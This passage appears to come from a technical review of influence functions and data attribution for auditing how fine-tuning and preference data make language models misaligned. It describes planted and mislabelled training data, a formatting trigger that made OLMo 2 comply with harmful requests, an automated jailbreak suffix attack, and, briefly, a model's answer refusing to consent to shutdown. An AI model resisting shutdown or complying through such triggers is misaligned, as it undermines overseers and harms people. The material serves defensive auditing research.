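| Vector filter | 57 s | 34 hours |

The first two times don't include approximating the Hessian. In Kowal and colleagues' tests on deliberately corrupted data, Concept Influence gave the most reliable rankings. The two probes did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were unreliable on faulty mathematics solutions, and the vector filter sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely. Presumably the probes don't register a wrong sum as evil, even if training on thousands of them makes a model behave worse.

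The vector filter also gives a high score to any response that shows the trait, even if the model would have written it anyway and can learn little from it. Projection difference corrects for this by subtracting the score of the model's own response, but the model then has to write a response to every prompt.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from preference pairs, so the formula applies with the preference loss in place of the ordinary one. Min and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour flattering ones. They then measured each pair's influence on the loss over a small trusted set. Influence scores identified the reversed pairs better than GPT-4o or outlier-detection methods did.

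The trusted set determines which biases the scores can reveal. The researchers used 2,629 pairs in which the better response was also concise to detect the bias towards length, and 171 pairs in which the better response was objective to detect flattery. A training pair that teaches the reward model to prefer warm, brief answers might score as helpful against the first set and harmful against the second.

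The team also applied the method to the original labels, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. That may not be far above the usual error rate, since *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 10% of pairs that looked most harmful from a set of about 8,500 and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy rose by 1.5%, which is about one standard error with 1,000 test pairs. Gradient similarity was no better than chance at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance.

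These scores describe the reward model, which affects the language model's values indirectly. A mislabelled pair affects those values only if it changes the reward for responses the language model writes during reinforcement learning.

### When the model writes its own training data

Influence functions assume a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes each batch of responses after training on the previous one, so deleting one response would change every later batch. Gradients also can't pass through the sampling step, because it picks discrete tokens at random.

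Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by treating each round separately, since the data are fixed within a round. They score a response by the inner product of two gradients, one of its training loss and one of a target function. The target function is the average, over the round's responses, of log π(y | x) times the advantage. A response with a negative score pushes the model against the overall direction of the round's training.

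In a simple game where the researchers could estimate the true advantages by simulation, the lowest-scoring records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. The researchers also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text and dropped responses with negative scores, about half of the total. Training passed the standard method's result in fewer than half the rounds and took about a quarter of the time.

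This makes the method useful for cleaning up training as it happens. It is less useful for explaining a finished model, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Suppose a response in round 3 makes the model slightly more likely to open with flattery, which the reward model rewards. If the change grows by 10% in each later round, it will be about 117 times as large after fifty rounds. The score from round 3 includes none of that growth.

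### Do the scores match retraining?

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but language models have many equally good parameter settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues recount the dispute that followed, in which Basu and colleagues found in 2021 that influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining neural networks. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that most of the mismatch arose because influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Influence functions predict what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on z, with penalties that keep its parameters and its outputs on the other data close to where they were.

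The reply explains the mismatch, but an auditor still wants to know how retraining would change the model. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC answered the revised question well, but they left open how closely that question reflects real training.

Other papers have tested the scores by retraining models. *Bergson* (2026) describes a library of attribution methods and a test on 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. In this kind of test, researchers train on many subsets of the data, predict each result by adding up the scores of the examples included, and correlate the predictions with the actual results. MAGIC, EK-FAC and SOURCE performed about as well as earlier papers had reported. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 270 small models to study how models learn grammar. Removing the highest-scoring sentences hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random, but the paper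 cautions that the scores do not predict how large the effect will be.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that the effect of deleting one example varies greatly with the randomness in training. A score that is accurate for one run may therefore be inaccurate for the next. Averaging scores over several runs should help, but it requires more training. Scores also transfer imperfectly between models. Paulo and colleagues found that scores computed on one model worked best for filtering that model's own data.

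An example's score also depends on the checkpoint used to compute it. Gradients shrink as the model learns, so an example that changed the model a great deal can appear to have had little effect when scored at the final checkpoint. Methods that use the inverse Hessian may partly correct for this, but gradient similarity does not. One remedy is to add up scores from several checkpoints.

MAGIC goes further and follows the whole training run, but the signal it carries backwards can grow very large over long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that this signal grew by 0.4–0.5% per step in the Bergson version. That compounds to a factor of between 54 and 147 after 1,000 steps, and hundreds of millions or more after 5,000.

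### Finding planted examples

Researchers often test attribution methods without retraining. They hide a few harmful examples among harmless ones, fine-tune a model until it misbehaves, and check whether a method ranks the harmful examples first. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. The table shows how often three methods correctly identified harmful data for Llama-2-7B. DataInf and LiSSA approximate influence functions, and representation similarity compares activations.

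| Harmless examples | DataInf | LiSSA | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 60 | 52.5% | 40.8% | 97.5% |
| 230 | 7.3% | 0.3% | 97.7% |

Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters need not change behaviour. The last objection seems too strong as stated, because the factor ∇f can convert a change in parameters into a change in behaviour if f measures the behaviour well. The log-probability of one harmful answer may not be a good enough measure.

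LiSSA's 0.3% in the bottom row is well below the 8% expected from guessing, so it must have systematically favoured harmless examples. Large gradients on the harmless examples could be the reason. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that methods using cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size, consistently beat methods using inner products at detecting unsafe data. In a later test, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that about 90% of the top ten examples chosen by LESS, a cosine method, were harmful, compared with 0.1% for ordinary influence functions. The paper's own method, which combines activations with their gradients, reached 99.6%.

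An example's effect depends on its weight and on the size and direction of its gradient, but cosine similarity uses only the direction. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that this is why very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly in their tests. An auditor who uses cosine similarity to find candidate examples should factor in weight and gradient size before judging how much each one mattered.

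Detecting harmful text is also a different task from explaining a model. Paulo and colleagues found that WildGuard, a safety classifier, almost perfectly identified the bad advice in a mixture of good and bad advice, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. Yet removing data by EK-FAC score changed the retrained models at least as much as removing it by WildGuard score. Some bad advice evidently affects the model more than the rest, and safety classifiers aren't designed to measure that difference.

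Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that comes closer to measuring causation. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern, and kept only the test questions that the models got right with those sentences and wrong without them, so the removed sentences must have mattered. With the best method, the removed sentences made up as much as 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for one pattern, but at most 30% for another, involving words like "himself". For facts, the figure never exceeded 35%. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

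### Groups and prompts

The influence scores of individual examples do not reliably add up to the influence of the group. In the hundred-example case, the estimates for the 99 ordinary examples sum to 0.140, but deleting them all changes θ by 0.832. Redundant examples cause the same problem in language models. For instance, each of a hundred near-identical helpline responses may have a score near zero. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* lists this among the method's limitations, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that redundancy consistently made attribution worse. An auditor should therefore group similar examples and test the group by retraining before concluding that none of them matters.

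The choice of prompts can also mislead an audit. Kowal and colleagues asked a misaligned model about taking revenge, and its violent answer also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, which measured the "evil" direction instead of the exact words, traced it to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and oppression. Grosse and colleagues found a similar dependence on wording in smaller models, where the top-ranked texts often shared only a phrase with the answer. In larger models, the texts shared the answer's theme. At every size, influence fell to almost nothing when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

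Safety data are especially easy to confuse with harmful data. To test detection methods, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then repeated the test with refusals of unsafe requests added to the harmless set. The table gives each method's detection score for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
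| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Representation similarity looked nearly perfect in the easier tests but lost much of its advantage in harder ones, because a refusal and a harmful answer can share a prompt and much of their vocabulary. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples could delete the data that taught the model to refuse.

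Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt should reduce such errors. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one, and their method worked for two of their four grammatical patterns only with this contrast. Paulo and colleagues use centred scores to make the same kind of comparison for values. They also recomputed the scores with only half of their prompts, tested the retrained models on all of them, and got much the same results. This suggests that the rankings reflected a general tendency more than the wording of particular prompts.

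## How evenly influence is spread

An auditor can use influence scores to estimate how much of the total effect comes from the few most influential examples. Most measurements so far are of pretraining data, and their results depend heavily on whether they report shares of influence or absolute amounts.

### The Anthropic measurements

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic measured how influence was distributed in four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They scored over five million 512-token passages of training text for their influence on each of a range of answers. A score of 1 means adding another copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making it about 2.7 times as probable.

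For the 52-billion-parameter model, they fitted curves to the top 500 scores, roughly the top 0.01%. A power law fitted best for most answers. In the three most extreme cases, which included an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, doubling the score leaves 34–47% as many passages above it. On a normal curve, going from four to eight standard deviations above the mean would leave about one in 50 billion. (The percentages treat the reported exponents, 2.1 to 2.57, as describing the density of scores. The paper's formula applies them to the cumulative distribution, but its statement that these three fits have infinite variance is true only for the density.)

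In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Yet for the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The answers contained far more than 1 nat of information, so the team concluded that the model had learned them from many passages together.

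These findings are compatible because a share measures influence relative to the total, whereas a score measures its absolute size. One per cent of five million passages is 50,000. If each of those raised an answer's log-probability by 0.001 nats, together they would raise it by 50 nats, but removing any one would make no noticeable difference. Even when the top 1% holds 52% of the influence, the effective sample size (ESS) of the scores could be as high as 180,000. The real figure must be lower because the scores within the top 1% are unequal.

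The team found no score above 1, but only among the passages it scanned. Under a power law, the highest score keeps rising as more passages are scanned. If the whole corpus were 100 times larger than the scan and the fitted curves continued, its highest score would typically be 3 to 10 times higher for most answers and 19 to 66 times higher for the three extreme ones. Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed some more influential passages.

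### Why positive influence alone is a crude measure

The 12–52% figure leaves out every passage with negative influence. Suppose 1,000 passages each have a score of 0.01 nats, 2.5 million have a score of 0.0001, and another 2.5 million have a score of −0.0001. The two larger groups cancel out, so the 1,000 passages account for the entire net effect of 10 nats. But the 2.5 million small positive scores add up to 250 nats, so the 1,000 passages account for only 3.8% of the positive influence. Grosse and colleagues suspect that their measure understates concentration for this reason, and they know of no good correction.

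Dividing by the net total creates a different problem, because shares can exceed 100%. In the example, the top 50,000 passages would hold about 149% of the net influence, and that percentage would grow without limit as the net total approached zero. Giving the positive, negative and net totals separately is clearer.

Errors in the scores can also make influence look more concentrated than it is, so some of the heavy tail may come from the method. Grosse and colleagues found that when a passage's influence came from only a few of its tokens, the passage often seemed irrelevant to the answer. They couldn't tell whether these cases were errors or real effects.

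### Later measurements

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored the influence of five million pretraining documents on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model and divided each score by the information in the answer to compare answers of different lengths. The top scores again followed a power law.

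Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Yet in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on mathematical answers, because that total was smaller. An auditor who looked only at shares would conclude that mathematical answers depended more on individual documents. The difference in shares may also be noise, since the top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

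Documents that influenced one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the others too, whereas different factual questions mostly drew on different documents. Averaging over unrelated facts therefore spreads the influence across more documents, while averaging over slope questions leaves it about as concentrated as before. Researchers measure values over many prompts, so their results also depend on whether the same documents influence each prompt. That might be true of a general habit of declining dangerous requests, as it was of the slope questions, but Ruis and colleagues did not study values, and they left out the fine-tuning data.

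*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) measured influence on a part of the model instead of on an answer. It studied induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the positive influence. Blocking the updates from those examples while the heads were forming delayed the heads, while blocking the same number of random examples had almost no effect. But the heads eventually became about as strong as usual, and they made some progress even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of examples during that period. The model could therefore learn the same thing from examples outside the top 10%.

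The influences of post-training examples may cancel out less. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which describes models fine-tuned to teach low-resource languages, reports that most of the SFT examples had a positive average influence on the validation set, as expected when training and validation data serve the same narrow purpose. Influences could cancel out much more in a general alignment set, where some examples encourage helpfulness and others encourage refusal.

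### Worst-case removal

An auditor can also ask for the smallest set of examples whose deletion would reverse a conclusion, such as "the model declines these requests more often than not". Testing every set is impractical. With 400 examples there are about a billion sets of four, and testing them at one second each would take 33 years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a shortcut for statistical studies in economics:

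1. Express the conclusion as a number that changes sign when the conclusion reverses.
2. Estimate each example's influence on that number.
3. Sort the examples and remove those that support the conclusion most, until the sum of their influences predicts a reversal.
4. Fit the model again without them and check.

They tried this on a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households. The study had estimated that access to loans reduced business profits by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

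More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Let Δ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion, N the number of examples, and σ the typical size of an example's influence multiplied by N. Removing the most influential fraction α is predicted to reverse the conclusion when

Δ/σ ≤ T(α)

where T(α) depends on the shape of the influence distribution and can't exceed √(α(1 − α)). If the influences are normally distributed, T is about 0.027 for the top 1%. The standard error is about σ/√N, so removing that 1% moves the result by 2.7 standard errors when N is 10,000, and by 27 when N is a million. A result can therefore be far too large to blame on random sampling and still depend on 1% of the data.

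A reversal that passes the final check is conclusive, but failing to find one proves little. The method can miss redundant examples, such as the hundred interchangeable helpline responses, though recomputing the influences after each removal can help. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to genetics, explains that the estimates are most accurate for small sets. If the method predicts that a reversal would require removing 40% of the data, the exact percentage is unreliable.

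### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied worst-case removal to leaderboards of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site computes the models' scores by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, to the votes. The table shows how many votes the researchers had to drop to change the top-ranked model.

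| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes dropped | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

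The top two models on Chatbot Arena were preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of a GPT-4 preview. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it favoured GPT-4's both times. Such upsets have a large influence because a vote's pull on the scores is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model should win 95% of the time, a loss pulls 19 times as hard as a win. For the same reason, DPO gives extra weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

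Still, two votes could decide the ranking only because the leaders were nearly tied. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times. If the result is 5,001 to 4,999, dropping three of the leader's wins puts the other model ahead. If it is 5,500 to 4,500, 1,001 wins must be dropped, although each win has the same influence in both cases. When Huang and colleagues removed all votes involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of two. After they removed the second to fifth models, it required dropping 63. That is only 0.1% of the original votes, so the near-tie doesn't explain all of the fragility.

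Random deletions were much less harmful. Dropping a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575, left its leader in place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, dropping a random 1% did not change the leader in any trial. Treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied made the rankings less fragile, but dropping 29 votes was still enough to change which models shared first place.

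Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The questions may matter more than the experts, since MT-bench was also fairly robust when a language model judged the answers. MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

### From leaderboards to reward models

Reward models score individual responses instead of whole models. They have no single ranking to overturn, so an auditor has to choose a conclusion to test, for example that declining a certain kind of request scores higher than answering it.

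A near-tie on such a question could be as fragile as the top ranking on Chatbot Arena, and reinforcement learning could magnify the effect. Suppose a set of 100,000 preference pairs contains 1,000 on one borderline request, with 510 favouring refusal and 490 favouring an answer. If the reward model learns about this request from those pairs alone, it scores refusals higher by log(510/490), or 0.04. With β = 0.05, the optimal new model multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(0.04/0.05), or 2.2. A model that started by refusing half the time would then refuse 69% of the time. Dropping 39 of the pairs that favour refusal, or 0.04% of the dataset, would reverse the reward gap, and the refusal rate would be 31% instead. If the original split had been 900 to 100, dropping 39 pairs would have made almost no difference.

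In practice, a reward model shares its parameters across topics, so other pairs would also affect how it scores responses to this request. Random variation between training runs could also reverse a gap of 0.04, so an auditor should repeat the training several times.

Overall performance is much harder to change. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with some labels swapped at random. Halving the average reward margin required swapping labels in 16% of the pairs for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. In a simple vote count, swapping 25% would halve the majority. A swap also does more damage than a deletion because it adds a vote for the other side. But these swaps were random, and Chatbot Arena's leader also kept first place after most random deletions.

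Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran a test closer to the worst case. They removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, and accuracy fell to chance. When they chose the pairs with influence functions instead, accuracy fell to about 56%. They did not look for the smallest set that would reverse a particular preference. The pairs ranked most helpful by the two methods also overlapped barely more than chance would predict, so an auditor using only one method could easily miss a smaller set.

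The Arena result therefore seems to apply to narrow questions on which the preference data are almost evenly split, but not to a reward model's general accuracy. These narrow questions may matter more for a model's values, since developers often disagree about requests where refusing and answering are both defensible.

### How to report concentration

A useful report includes a cumulative influence curve, which shows the share of total influence held by the top 1, 10, 100 and more examples. It should give numbers of examples as well as percentages, and plot positive and negative influence separately. It should also give the largest share held by any one example and the absolute size of that example's effect, for example in nats or percentage points of refusals, because even a 30% share is harmless if the total is negligible.

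Neither figure shows how close the model is to behaving differently, so the report also needs the smallest reversing set. The table compares two imaginary sets of 10,000 examples. In both, the examples raise the log-odds of refusing a request by a total of 5, and the conclusion being tested is that the model refuses more often than not. The calculation assumes that influences add up exactly.

| | Even influence, narrow margin | One dominant example, wide margin |
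|---|---|---|
| Final log-odds of refusing | 0.01 | 2 |
| Largest single share | 0.01% | 30% |
| Share of the top 100 examples | 1% | 31% |
| Smallest reversing set | 21 | 1,430 |

The dataset with perfectly even influence is by far the easier one to overturn.

For a real model, an auditor should describe the reversing set as the smallest one found, because a smaller one may exist. The auditor should also report the exact conclusion, the predicted effect of removing the set, the result after retraining without it, and the result of removing the same number of examples at random.

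Each of these figures applies to one behaviour, one set of prompts and one attribution method, so a curve for flattery doesn't show how influence is spread for refusals. It also helps to print the top examples, because readers can't tell from a curve whether any lack the property under study, as some did in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues.

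## Removing examples and training again

An influence score predicts how a model would behave after training on different data. To check the prediction, an auditor has to train the model again on that data.

### The procedure and its controls

A full retraining test has five steps:

1. Rank the examples by their estimated influence on a chosen behaviour.
2. Remove the highest-ranked share, for example 20%, train again from the same starting model, and measure the behaviour.
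3. Do the same without the lowest-ranked share.
4. Do the same without a random share of equal size.
5. Do the same without the examples that a content classifier rates as most harmful.

If the ranking is informative, removing the top-ranked examples should weaken the behaviour more than removing examples at random, and removing the bottom-ranked examples should not weaken it. Comparing these results with the classifier's shows whether influence scores add anything beyond what can be learned from reading the text.

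Each step needs several runs. Suppose the misalignment rates of identical runs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which would hide an effect of 5 points. Averaging 12 runs on each side reduces that standard deviation to 1.6 points, and the same effect is clear.

Removing data also shortens training. One pass through 5,900 examples in batches of 16 takes 369 steps. Removing a fifth of the examples reduces this to 295, so the model may change less regardless of which examples are removed. Repeating some of the remaining examples restores the number of steps but gives those examples extra weight. A simpler control is to train another model with the same number of examples removed at random, so that both models train on equally many examples for equally many steps.

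An auditor should also measure behaviours that the removal was not supposed to affect. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee describe a run in which filtering seemed to stop a model from citing ethical frameworks. But on every other behaviour, too, the model scored like one that had never been fine-tuned. It had apparently learned very little from fine-tuning, so the result was not evidence that the filter had worked.

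### Bad advice, ranked by influence

Paulo and colleagues ran the full test on their 5,900 examples of bad career advice. For each condition, they combined four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. The rates are approximate.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
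| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | 47% |

Repeating examples to keep the number of steps constant made almost no difference to the influence results.

The misalignment does not depend on the most influential fifth of the examples. Without them, the remaining 4,720 still misaligned the model nearly as much as the full set did. The examples clearly differ in their effects, though. Removing the least influential ones increased misalignment by about twice as much as removing the most influential ones reduced it. The least influential examples may have been limiting the misalignment, since much of their advice is only mildly bad. One recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media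 at random.

Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what makes an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but the correlation was moderate, and choosing examples by those qualities changed the model less than choosing them by influence. An example's length and loss predicted its influence little or not at all.

The researchers split the ranked data into ten equal groups, from most to least influential, and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rates for the groups in between mostly followed the ranking.

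The number of training steps matters when the training set is very small. In these runs, 1% of the data was 59 examples, or four batches, and the learning rate took ten steps to reach its maximum, so a single pass over 1% of the data caused little misalignment. When the researchers repeated the examples until the number of updates matched a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the usual misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced barely any. Someone who ran only the single pass would have wrongly concluded that 59 examples are too few to cause misalignment.

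Rankings transferred only partly between models. Two runs of the same model produced rankings that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar set of bad car advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Removing data based on another model's scores usually still moved misalignment in the predicted direction, but by less. Rankings were not noticeably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families.

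### Mixtures of harmful and ordinary data

Kowal and colleagues used datasets in which half the examples were harmful or faulty and half were ordinary. They ranked the examples, retrained the models, and had a judge model score how "evil" the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score substantially on every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% often produced a much higher score than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full mixture scored about 1, and the model trained on the top-ranked subset scored roughly ten times higher.

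These results are weaker evidence of concentration than they look. A good ranking puts harmful examples first, so the top 10–20% contains few ordinary ones to dilute them. A random selection from the harmful half might also have beaten the full mixture. Showing that particular harmful examples matter more than others requires comparing harmful examples with each other, as in the career-advice experiment.

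Kowal and colleagues also tested real conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score but an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since evil scores rose with the amount of data under every ranking method.

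Rosser and Lee tried a similar mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. Each method removed half of the 12,000 examples.

| Ranking method | Bad examples among the 6,000 left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Activation probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

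Training on the full mixture gave a misalignment rate of 18.7%. EK-FAC, which did best on career advice, barely beat random removal here. It left fewer bad examples in the data than the activation method did, but the resulting model was twice as misaligned, so EK-FAC presumably left more of the examples that mattered. The researchers give no margins of error for these rates, so some of the gap could be noise. Still, when a judge can tell good examples from bad, using it to choose which to remove is hard to beat. Influence scores are more useful when all the examples look equally bad or equally harmless.

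### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

The datasets above were harmful by design, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, describes a harmful behavior that arose by accident in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model declined to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still declined the original request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

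The researchers ranked the 378,000 preference pairs with a probe. To build it, they took 150 such requests and averaged the difference in the model's activations between the compliant response written after DPO and the refusal written before it. They then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one declined.

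They changed the data in three ways, repeated the DPO stage, and tested the models on 120 real user prompts, with 100 answers to each. The last entry in the middle column is an estimate that assumes the pairs drew equally on all the source models.

| Change to the preference data | Pairs affected | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the same pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 78% |
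| Drop every pair involving four of the 20 source models | about 140,000 (37%) | 84% |

Removing pairs did not noticeably hurt the model's mathematics or instruction following, although it declined slightly more harmless requests. Swapping labels also slightly lowered its accuracy in mathematics. At 30,000 pairs, the probe beat both a language-model judge and a gradient method, but those two did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. The probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

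Because swapping worked, the researchers suspected that many pairs were mislabelled. They may be right, but swapping would push the model towards refusal even if the original labels were correct. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model should comply with some of the prompts, such as one asking for a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance. The data also contain pairs that already push towards refusal, including one that rewards the model for declining to write a sarcastic critique of a children's programme. The model's final behaviour reflects the balance between these pairs and those that favour compliance.

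Besides the OLMo 2 case, Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on the preference data for Olmo 3, and on another open dataset called Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models more willing to fulfil certain harmful requests. In the same line of work, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Retraining tests would probably miss a change like this, because researchers have to choose which behaviour to measure and would be unlikely to think of this one.

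### Concentration in sources

Dropping four source models had the largest effect on OLMo 2, but it also removed over four times as many pairs as filtering with the probe did. A fair control would drop four models at random. The researchers chose the four models whose preferred responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, but each of their four ranking methods produced a different set. The 84% figure comes from the most effective set.

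Influence can be concentrated in one source even when no single example in it has much effect. Suppose 100,000 training examples come from 20 sources of equal size. Each example from one source raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.001, and the other sources have no effect. Together, that source's 5,000 examples raise the log-odds by 5, enough to increase the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 60%.

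Now suppose the influence scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 5,000 highest-scoring examples will include only about 300 from the harmful source, and removing all 5,000 lowers the rate of the behaviour to about 53%. An auditor would probably conclude that the behaviour is spread across the whole dataset. But averaging the scores by source reduces the error to 0.00014, and the harmful source then stands out by seven standard errors. Removing that source brings the rate back to 1%.

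The habit of doubting that the year was 2026 also remained after the prompts about dates were removed, apparently because the model learned it from the remaining Gemini responses.

A data source can also teach a model lessons that the source's creators did not intend. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on Tulu 3's SFT data, which combine many smaller datasets. One of those datasets, with about 11,000 prompts, teaches the model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of its prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model learned to reject true claims in the same format as well. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

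The researchers retrained models with different numbers of the 250 examples. Using fewer of them, or adding examples that accept true claims, made the model reject fewer true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts reduced the mistaken rejections further, so the 250 examples were not their only cause.

Murray and colleagues traced other habits to particular sources without running a full retraining test for each. 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 created it, and the model sometimes says that Ai2 created other companies' models too. About 85% of the uses of "elucidate" are in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code. An auditor looking only for harmful content would not flag any of these examples.

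### Filtering a million examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied the retraining test to all 939,343 of Tulu 3's SFT examples. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. To save time, they computed gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe responses and trained four larger models, with three runs for each condition.

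The table shows how often an automated attack succeeded. The attack searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to the request.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
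| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering did best on every model, with little change in general ability. The random column matters most for the 8-billion-parameter model, where removing a random fifth of the data accounts for two points of the 4.7-point improvement. The attack still often succeeded against the smaller models, so most of their weakness has some other cause or is spread through the remaining data.

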